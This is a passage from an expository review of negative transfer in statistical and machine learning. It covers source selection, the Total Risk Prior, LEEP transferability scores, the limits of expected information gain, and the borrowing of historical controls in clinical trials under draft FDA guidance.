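Healthy bridges of different shapes vibrate at different frequencies, so the method first shifts and stretches the target's readings until the healthy ones match the source's in average and spread. It adjusts this alignment as inspections reveal the target's actual condition. The baseline was a classifier trained only on the target bridge, starting with three examples of damage.

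Transfer worked well between the first two bridges. It needed inspections for 10% and 12% of readings, depending on the direction, compared with 23% and 32% for the target-only classifier, and its final scores were as good or better.

Transfer was less reliable from the first bridge to the third. Over 100 repeats with different splits of the data, the weakest tenth of the transfer results fell below the target-only classifier at some stages. The average was still good, so reporting only the average would have hidden this harm.

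The method assumed that a few healthy readings were enough to align the bridges, and that assumption probably failed. It had 14 healthy readings from the third bridge, compared with 70 in the transfers between the first two. If readings are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 14 values is typically off by about 20%, compared with about 8% for 70 values. If the estimate is 20% too high, a reading 5 true standard deviations from the healthy average appears to be only 4.2 away, so severe damage could look milder than it is.

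Inspections did not always correct a poor start. When Poole and colleagues gave the classifier a prior that allowed only small changes to the alignment, the worst case they examined barely changed even after the classifier had received all the data. The classifier's final average score was slightly below that of the target-only classifier. A wider prior let the inspections correct a similar case but made the early predictions less certain.

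How the method chooses inspections can make the problem worse. It mostly requests them when the classifier is uncertain, so a classifier that is confidently wrong may rarely receive the labels that would correct it. The bandit learner that neglected the best arm had the same difficulty. Poole and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing inspections at random, with a higher probability when the classifier is uncertain but some chance even when it is confident.

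### Testing each source on held-out data

Fang, Qin and Fan (2025), in *Transfer learning under latent space model*, use held-out data to choose sources for predicting links in a network, such as which countries trade a particular product. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 80% of the target's pairs of countries at random. Fit one model to these pairs alone and one more with each source.
2. Measure each model's prediction loss on the remaining 20%.
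3. Repeat this three times and average each model's losses.
4. Keep a source if its average loss minus the target-only average is at most ι × s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the target-only loss across the repeats, and ι is a small positive number that the user chooses.

Suppose the target-only losses are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Their average is 0.52 and s is 0.02, so with ι = 1 the procedure keeps any source with an average loss of up to 0.54. It drops a source with a loss of 0.60 but keeps one with a loss of 0.53, even though that source made the predictions slightly worse.

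Fang and colleagues' rule keeps a source unless there is evidence that it harms, while Guo's rejects a source unless there is evidence that it helps. Guo's rule is safer when a bad source would do serious harm. Fang and colleagues' cut-off is also imprecise because it depends on only three repeats. Even if the repeats were independent and normally distributed, s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 times its true value.

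In simulations with five similar and five dissimilar sources, the procedure found essentially all the similar ones. It kept none of the dissimilar ones when the two groups were clearly separated, but 3% to 9% of them when similarity varied within each group.

That tests whether the procedure recognises dissimilar sources, which are not necessarily harmful. In one simulation with 200 nodes, using all ten sources, including the dissimilar ones, reduced the relative error in the nodes' estimated positions from 0.177 for the target-only model to 0.138. But it raised the error in each node's general tendency to form links from 0.052 to 0.060. With only the selected sources, both errors were lower than in the target-only model, at 0.044 and 0.047.

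Fang and colleagues predicted trade in beet pulp among 75 countries and regions, with trade in six other products as possible sources. Given all the data, their method for selecting sources kept beer, bread and chicken meat. They also ran 50 repeated tests in which they hid some of the links. On average, the method predicted the hidden links better than a model that used only the beet pulp data or one that used all six sources. It also did best at predicting political concessions from other kinds of event, such as protests and threats.

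Held-out tests need a lot of target data to detect modest harm. Suppose a transferred model is 2 percentage points less accurate than a target-only one, and exactly one of the two is right in 10% of cases. It then takes about 1,000 test cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 3 points, larger than the harm itself. Adding source data gradually has the same problem. People who use transfer because they have few target labels therefore have trouble checking whether it worked.

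### Estimating how much to borrow

Testing sources one at a time can also miss sources that help only in combination. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (Wycoff, Arab and Singh, 2026) gives an example with two source datasets. In each, the outcome falls as the input rises. The second dataset has higher inputs and higher outcomes overall, so a line fitted to both datasets together slopes upwards. The target data cover both ranges and also slope upwards. Each source alone has the wrong slope, so a test of single sources could reject both, even though together they give the right one.

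The Total Risk Prior is designed to use such combinations. It works with linear regression and gives each source a switch that includes or excludes it. For any setting of the switches, the method finds the coefficients that minimise the expected squared error across all the included sources together. It centres the prior for the target's coefficients on these values, and a separate parameter controls how strongly the prior pulls the target's coefficients towards them.

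The learner estimates the switches, the strength of the pull and all the coefficients at once, using both the source and target data. It then averages over the plausible settings instead of choosing one. If the target data conflict with a source, the learner can exclude that source or weaken the pull. A method that fits the sources first and then keeps the result fixed can't later remove a bad source.

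With a single source and unlimited data, the odds in favour of including it are approximately

( ‖β₀‖ / ‖β₀ − β₁‖ )^(P + 1).

Here β₀ and β₁ are the target and source coefficients, P is the number of coefficients in each task, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. The formula assumes even prior odds and large differences between the coefficients.

Suppose the target's coefficients are 30 and 10, which sum to 40. A source with coefficients of 20 and 10 differs by a total of 10, so the odds of including it are (40/10)³, or 64 to 1. A source with coefficients of −10 and 20 differs by 50, so the odds are (40/50)³, or about 0.5 to 1, a probability of 34%.

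The prior is centred on zero if every source is excluded, so the method favours a source whose coefficients are closer to the target's than zero is. Dar and colleagues found a similar condition when they compared transfer with ridge regression. The choice becomes almost all or nothing when there are many coefficients. In this limit, a source that is just 1% closer than zero has odds of about 56 to 1 in its favour with 399 coefficients.

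Wycoff and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the method settles on the right sources if exactly one combination of them matches the target. The proof also assumes that the prior for the strength of the pull gives enough probability to very large values. They designed the method for small datasets, where this guarantee is less reassuring.

In a genetic application with 36 source datasets and 399 coefficients, they report better predictions than two other transfer methods and several standard baselines, especially when the source data were limited. The method required more computation because the simplest algorithm tended to get stuck on one set of sources, so they had to use a slower one that explores the alternatives more thoroughly.

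### Transferability scores

An engineer choosing among dozens of pretrained networks may not have time to fine-tune them all. Transferability scores offer a cheaper comparison, because they need only the source model's outputs on some labelled target examples. One of the best known is LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P̂(yᵢ | z) θ_z(xᵢ) ).

Here xᵢ is one of n target examples and yᵢ is its correct label. The source model assigns xᵢ a probability θ_z(xᵢ) of having source label z. P̂(y | z) is the probability of target label y given source label z, estimated from the target data.

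Suppose there are four brain scans, two with tumours and two without, and a source model that can output only the unrelated labels A and B.

| Scan | Correct label | Source model's probability of A | Resulting probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Tumour | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Healthy | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.74 |

The probabilities of A sum to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from scans with tumours, so A goes with "tumour" 80% of the time. By the same calculation, B goes with "tumour" 20% of the time. The probability of a tumour in the first scan is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging the logs of the last column gives a LEEP of −0.39. A source model that gave every scan the same probabilities would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

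That is also the lowest possible score for these scans. LEEP can never be worse than guessing from how common each target label is, because it uses the target data to find the best match between source and target labels. If the source model swapped A and B, its score would stay the same. A low LEEP therefore means that the source model's outputs carry little information about the target labels, and no score means that the source will do harm.

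A perfect ranking would not reveal harm either. Suppose three source models reach 82%, 80% and 77% accuracy after fine-tuning, and their scores rank them in that order. With the same scores, all three sources do harm if a network trained only on the target reaches 85%, and all three help if it reaches 70%.

LogME, another common score, has the same limitation. It fits a Bayesian linear model to the source network's features and measures how probable the target labels are under that model.

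Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Risk Map*, used LEEP while fine-tuning networks to outline tumours and types of tissue in brain scans. They scored each pixel and gave more weight to those where they expected transfer to be difficult. On the tissue scans, this raised the average overlap with experts' outlines from 0.886 to 0.902, where 1 is a perfect match.

The paper concludes that its method avoids negative transfer. However, every method in the comparison began with a source model, so the experiment shows only that this method fine-tunes better than the others. The experiment also kept the network's feature extractor fixed, so fine-tuning could not correct any unsuitable features there.

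Their published formula also contradicts their explanation. A high LEEP score means transfer is easy, but the formula gives the most weight to the pixels with the highest scores. Unless the code reverses the scale, the method concentrates on the easiest pixels, and the improvement needs a different explanation.

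## Assessing the risk before any data are collected

Held-out tests and transferability scores both need target data, and the scores also need a trained source model. Before any data are collected, an analyst has only the learner's model, its prior and the planned design (how many records, and from whom). From these, the analyst can work out how well the learner would perform under any conditions they can specify, but not which of those conditions hold.

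### Why expected information gain gives no warning

Researchers who plan Bayesian experiments often compare designs by their expected information gain. This is the gain about θ that the learner predicts for itself:

expected gain = E[ KL(p_θ ‖ p) ].

Here p_θ is the learner's prediction of the source data for a given θ, p is its overall prediction, and E averages over its prior for θ.

The actual gain is KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ p_θ*), where q is the distribution of real data. The learner doesn't know q, so for each θ it uses its own prediction p_θ instead, which makes the second term zero. Only that term can make the gain negative, so the calculated gain is never below zero, even when transfer would do harm.

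The expected gain can even be higher for an overconfident learner. In the Gaussian example, a record is the sum of θ, the clinic's own effect ψ, and noise. A learner with a prior variance of 1 for ψ has an expected gain of 0.35 nats. A second learner, who is surer that ψ is small and uses a variance of 0.1, has a higher expected gain of 0.52 nats. But if θ* = 1 and ψ is really 3, the first learner's actual gain is −0.03 nats and the second's is −1.29.

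### When a wrong prior also chooses the questions

The problem gets worse if the learner uses expected gain to decide what data to collect. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied this in adaptive design optimization, a method that recalculates expected gain after every answer and then asks the question with the highest expected gain.

In one set of simulations, the learner had to determine whether a person's memory fades according to a power law or an exponential law. The chance of recalling an item after x seconds is a(x + 1)^(−b) under the power law and a·e^(−bx) under the exponential law. Because the task was to identify the law, the starting level a and the forgetting rate b were source-specific effects. The learner initially gave the two laws equal odds, but its priors for a and b did not match the simulated people.

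On average, the learner began by favouring the wrong law. Choosing the delays adaptively made this worse than using a fixed schedule. The experiments show how a wrong prior misleads a learner, but they don't show a negative transfer gap because they had no separate target task.

A ten-second delay shows how the error arises. In one condition, the learner started with a uniform prior over forgetting rates from 0 to 1, so it predicted 19% recall after ten seconds under the power law and only 5% under the exponential law. But the simulated people who followed the exponential law forgot slowly and would recall about 59% of items at that delay. Each early success therefore multiplied the odds of the power law over the exponential law, the true one, by nearly four. The large difference between the two predictions also makes such a delay look like a good one to test.

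Adaptive design did much better when the learner already knew the right law and only had to estimate its parameters. It beat the fixed schedule there even with a wrong prior. The learner's goal in that problem is to estimate every unknown quantity, so no nuisance parameter can distort how it interprets the answers.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell advise researchers to simulate the experiment in advance with several possible populations and check that the learner reaches the right answer in each.

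### Simulating possible true worlds

The same idea works for transfer:

1. Write down the learner's model, its priors and the planned source data.
2. Choose a possible true world, meaning a value of θ* and a source-specific effect ψ.
3. Simulate many source datasets from that world.
4. Update the learner on each dataset and record the log of posterior over prior probability at θ*. The average is the actual gain in that world.
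5. Repeat for other worlds and map where the gain is negative.

The analyst can compute the gain because θ* is known in a simulation. In the Gaussian example, a thousand simulated records per world would typically be enough to estimate the gain to within about 0.01 nats. That example is also simple enough to calculate exactly, and the table shows the result.

| True θ* | ψ = −2 | ψ = −1 | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 | ψ = 3 |
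|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.03 | +0.35 | +0.47 | +0.35 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.78 | +0.10 | +0.72 | +1.10 | +1.22 | +1.10 |

A clinic effect of 3 does serious harm if the drug has no effect, but it helps if the drug's effect is 2. An analyst who simulated only cases where the drug works would miss the worst result in the table.

If the clinic effects follow the learner's prior, about 17% of worlds are harmful when θ* = 1, and about 16% when θ* also varies according to the prior. The expected gain of +0.35 nats is an average over that whole prior, so it does not show that roughly one world in six is harmful.

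If clinic effects actually centre on 3 rather than 0, with the same spread, the harmful share for θ* = 1 rises to about 52% and the average gain falls to −0.15 nats. The expected gain stays at 0.35 nats because it depends only on the learner's assumptions.

All these figures compare the learner before and after it receives the source data. If the plan includes target data, the analyst should simulate those too and compare the result with that of a learner trained only on the target data.

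### Three simulated settings

In simulations of this kind, Sloman, Bharti and colleagues found harm in 42%, 25% and 58% of worlds drawn from the learner's prior. In the harmful worlds, losses were generally larger when the true source-specific effect had a low probability under that prior.

The 42% figure comes from a linear model with one shared coefficient, θ, and three source-specific coefficients. All four had the same prior, but the features attached to the source-specific coefficients had values around 10, while the feature attached to θ was usually between −1 and 1. The learner used the most informative of 10,000 candidate records, but even that record's expected information gain was less than about 0.01 nats.

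The 42% is less alarming than it sounds, because the typical change here was less than 0.1 nats. A record that contains almost no information about θ will move the learner's belief slightly towards the truth in about half of all worlds and slightly away from it in the rest. An analyst should therefore report the size of the losses as well as how often they occur.

The 25% comes from a model of a person's choices, in which the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(ψx − θ)). The shared parameter θ is a stable preference, and ψ might reflect how accurately the person perceives the options in one setting. The researcher chooses x, a property of the question. At x = 0, ψ has no influence on the answer, so the learner's likelihood is correct and harm is impossible. The simulation's list of possible questions must have left out x = 0, and including it would have removed the problem.

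In the third setting, the learner saw noisy values of a smooth curve at two neighbouring points. The curve was the sum of two random curves, and θ was the distance over which the first one typically changed. The corresponding distance for the second curve and the exact shape of the combined curve were both source-specific effects.

The larger simulation error in this setting probably makes the 58% too high. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues estimated each prediction by averaging over random draws, using 100 draws for the prediction given θ* and 10,000 for the overall prediction. The log of an average tends to be too low when there are few draws, so the prediction given θ* looked worse than it was. This lowered the estimated gain and made some harmless worlds look harmful. Repeating the calculation with more draws would show how much the 58% changes.

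### Can the design separate the two effects?

A full simulation may take a lot of work, but two quicker checks can reveal a risky design. The first is for collinearity, meaning that two influences rise and fall together in the data. If the best-nursed patients also get the highest doses, it's hard to tell from the records which of the two helped them.

For a linear model, the analyst can use the design and the priors, without any outcomes, to calculate how far the estimate of θ will move on average for each unit by which the real ψ differs from the learner's guess. The table assumes that dose and quality of nursing are on the same scale, and that they, the noise and both priors each have a variance of 1.

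| Correlation between dose and nursing | Shift with 100 records | Shift with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More records solve the problem when the correlation is high but imperfect. When it is perfect, the learner attributes half of any surprise about the nursing to the drug, however many records it has. This happens when the records come from a single old clinic that treated every patient the same way.

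### Which prediction is more fragile?

The other check is to make the source-specific effect more extreme and see whether the learner's prediction given θ* deteriorates faster than its overall prediction. If it does, the gain falls, and under the conditions of Theorem 4.8 it falls without limit.

In the Gaussian example, a large clinic effect adds about ψ²/4 to the mismatch given θ* and about ψ²/8 to the overall mismatch, so the gain falls by about ψ²/8. The overconfident learner with a prior variance of 0.1 had a higher expected gain, but its gain falls by about 0.29ψ², more than twice as fast.

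The analyst should compare the two predictions only over the range of effects that could actually occur.

### Spending records on the source-specific effect

A planned experiment can reduce the risk by collecting data about ψ itself. Suppose the old clinic can provide ten records in total. Each comes from either a treated patient, whose outcome reflects θ + ψ, or an untreated patient, whose outcome reflects only ψ. The table uses the priors from the Gaussian example, with θ* = 1.

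| Untreated | Treated | Expected gain | Actual gain if ψ = 0 | Actual gain if ψ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.52 | +0.65 | −1.02 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.73 | +0.69 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.93 | +0.75 | +0.68 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.73 | +0.54 | +0.60 |

An unusual clinic badly misleads a learner that has data only on treated patients. An even split between treated and untreated patients protects the learner and also gives the best result at an ordinary clinic. Adding more untreated patients makes the results worse, because each one replaces a treated patient and the learner is left with too little evidence about the drug.

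Expected gain gives the second and fourth plans the same score, 0.73, even though one does harm at the unusual clinic and the other helps. Expected gain also discourages a learner that plans one record at a time from starting with an untreated patient, because that record alone contains no information about the drug.

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues found a conflict between the two goals in all three settings. In the preference model, questions with x near zero are best for learning θ, while questions with x far from zero are best for learning ψ. With the smooth curves, points near earlier observations are best for learning θ, and distant points are best for learning the whole curve.

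To guide the choice, they propose a second score, the expected gain about ψ for a learner that already knows θ. They suggest alternating between the two scores but do not specify when to switch.

The second score is 1.20 nats for all four plans in the table, so it can't be used to choose between them. A learner that already knew the drug's effect could subtract it from a treated patient's outcome, so treated and untreated patients would be equally informative about the nursing. The real learner doesn't know the drug's effect, so it needs the untreated patients. Simulating both clinics shows the difference.

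Another option is to score each question by how much it is expected to reveal about the model and its parameters together. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell hoped that this would balance the two goals in their memory simulations, but it gave no consistent advantage. They also describe an earlier experiment on how people weigh present against future rewards, which used three-quarters of its questions to estimate each person's parameters before testing which model was right. That took 80 questions per person, which would be hard to justify if each question were an invasive medical test.

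### Clinical trials that borrow earlier patients

Advance checking is most developed in clinical trials. A trial normally compares treated patients with a control group who don't get the drug. When patients are scarce, as with rare diseases or children, researchers may add control patients from earlier trials. The earlier patients are the source, and the new trial is the target. The main danger is drift, a difference between the old and new control patients caused by changes in care or in who enrols.

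Before the trial starts, statisticians simulate it thousands of times under chosen assumptions. The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is the share of simulated trials that meet the criterion for success when the drug has no effect. Power is the share that meet it when the drug works. With 10,000 simulated trials, an estimated false-positive rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points.

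Suppose a blood-pressure trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers can add 100 earlier controls. They declare success if the treated patients' advantage is more than 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% if they don't add the earlier controls. The table shows what happens when the drug has no effect but the new patients improve more than the earlier ones did for unrelated reasons. These results can be calculated without simulation.

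| Drift (points) | No borrowing | Always pool the controls | Pool unless the controls differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 23% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 37% | 8% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 69% | 3% |

The trial without borrowing learns only from the target task, so these are direct comparisons with the right baseline. If earlier patients improved less than the current controls, adding them makes the control group look worse and a useless drug look effective.

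The last column is for a method that tests at the 5% level whether the two control groups differ, and leaves out the earlier patients if they do. This test catches large drifts but often misses moderate ones, so the false-positive rate rises and then falls as the drift grows. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) reports a similar pattern for more sophisticated methods that borrow less as the old and new controls diverge. In its simulations, borrowing was appropriate when the new controls' response rate was close to the earlier rate of about 20%. As the new rate increased above that, the false-positive rate rose and then fell.

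*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) simulated studies that compare several groups with one control group. Borrowing historical control data raised the chance of at least one false positive when the event rate among current controls was 1.25 or 1.5 times the historical rate, while methods that did not borrow were unaffected. For rare events, the borrowing methods exceeded the intended error rate even when the current and historical rates were the same, unless the researchers changed the size of the current control group.

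Borrowing is attractive because it can increase power. In the blood-pressure example, if the drug really lowers blood pressure by 4 points and there is no drift, pooling raises the power from 81% to 90%. But if there is drift in the other direction, and the new patients improve by 2 points less than the earlier ones, the power falls to 69%.

To hold the false-positive rate at 2.5% with a drift of 2 points, researchers would have to raise the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors. The power with no drift would then be 69%, compared with 81% without borrowing. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) states the general rule that strict control of the false-positive rate prevents any gain in power from borrowing. It proposes setting an explicit allowance for extra false positives and lost power according to how much the old and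 new data conflict.

### Current FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on these methods in January 2026. Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still called it a draft in June. The guidance does not bind companies or the agency.

According to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), conventional trials almost always limit the false-positive rate to 2.5%. The agency accepts that this limit may not suit a trial that borrows information. Such a trial might instead declare success when the posterior probability that the drug works is high enough, such as 98%. The reliability of that probability depends on the prior, so the FDA asks companies to justify the prior in detail and fix it in advance.

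The guidance distinguishes the analysis prior, which the learner will use on the real data, from the design prior, which generates the simulated worlds. If the two are the same, the simulation can only show how well the trial would do if the learner's beliefs were right, a weakness it shares with expected information gain. The FDA therefore recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

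It also asks companies to simulate a broad range of conflicts between the prior and the new data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. The damage in the Gaussian map was greatest in this kind of case, when the drug was useless and the clinic's own effect was large.

The guidance gives examples of borrowing. The main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, combined a phase 3 trial with data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the agency approved the treatment in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses of pediatric trials borrowed data from adult trials. Reviewers judged this reasonable because the underlying disease is similar in both groups, although it progresses differently.

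When a trial in children borrows data from adults, the amount borrowed matters. FDA points out that with full borrowing, the adult results alone would already meet the usual standard for success, and would often overwhelm the children's results. Companies can discount the adult data by a fixed amount, or use a method that discounts them more when the children's results differ. The agency notes that the second approach protects better against conflict between the two sets of results but requires more choices, such as how quickly borrowing should decline.

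Companies can make those choices easier to judge by reporting the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of new patients who would provide as much information as the prior. An effective sample size of 300 children in a trial of 50 would deserve close scrutiny, whatever the average results of the simulations.

### The result depends on the worlds simulated

Two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan if they make different assumptions about drift. In the blood-pressure trial with pooled controls, one analyst might draw the drift from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average false-positive rate is then 3.5%, which many people would accept. Another analyst, who thinks care has improved since the earlier trials, might centre the same curve on 2 points and get a rate of 14%. Both calculations are correct, and the plan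 doesn't show which assumption is right.

Earlier data can help set the range. If control groups in ten past trials differed from one another by up to 3 points, an analyst has no good reason to limit the range to 1 point. But using earlier data is also a form of transfer, since it assumes that the next trial will differ from the past ones about as much as they differed from each other.

Simulations can also leave out whole kinds of difference. All the worlds in the Gaussian map add the clinic's effect to the drug's. If good nursing makes the drug work better, perhaps because patients take it more regularly, no value of ψ in that model describes the real clinic. Running more simulations from the same formula would not reveal the mistake.

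To avoid guessing the size of the drift, analysts can calculate how large it must be before the false-positive rate passes an agreed limit, then ask clinicians whether a drift of that size is plausible. In the pooled blood-pressure trial, a drift of about 0.8 points would bring the rate to a limit of 5%. A drift that small would be hard to rule out, so the trial's researchers should borrow less or recruit more controls.
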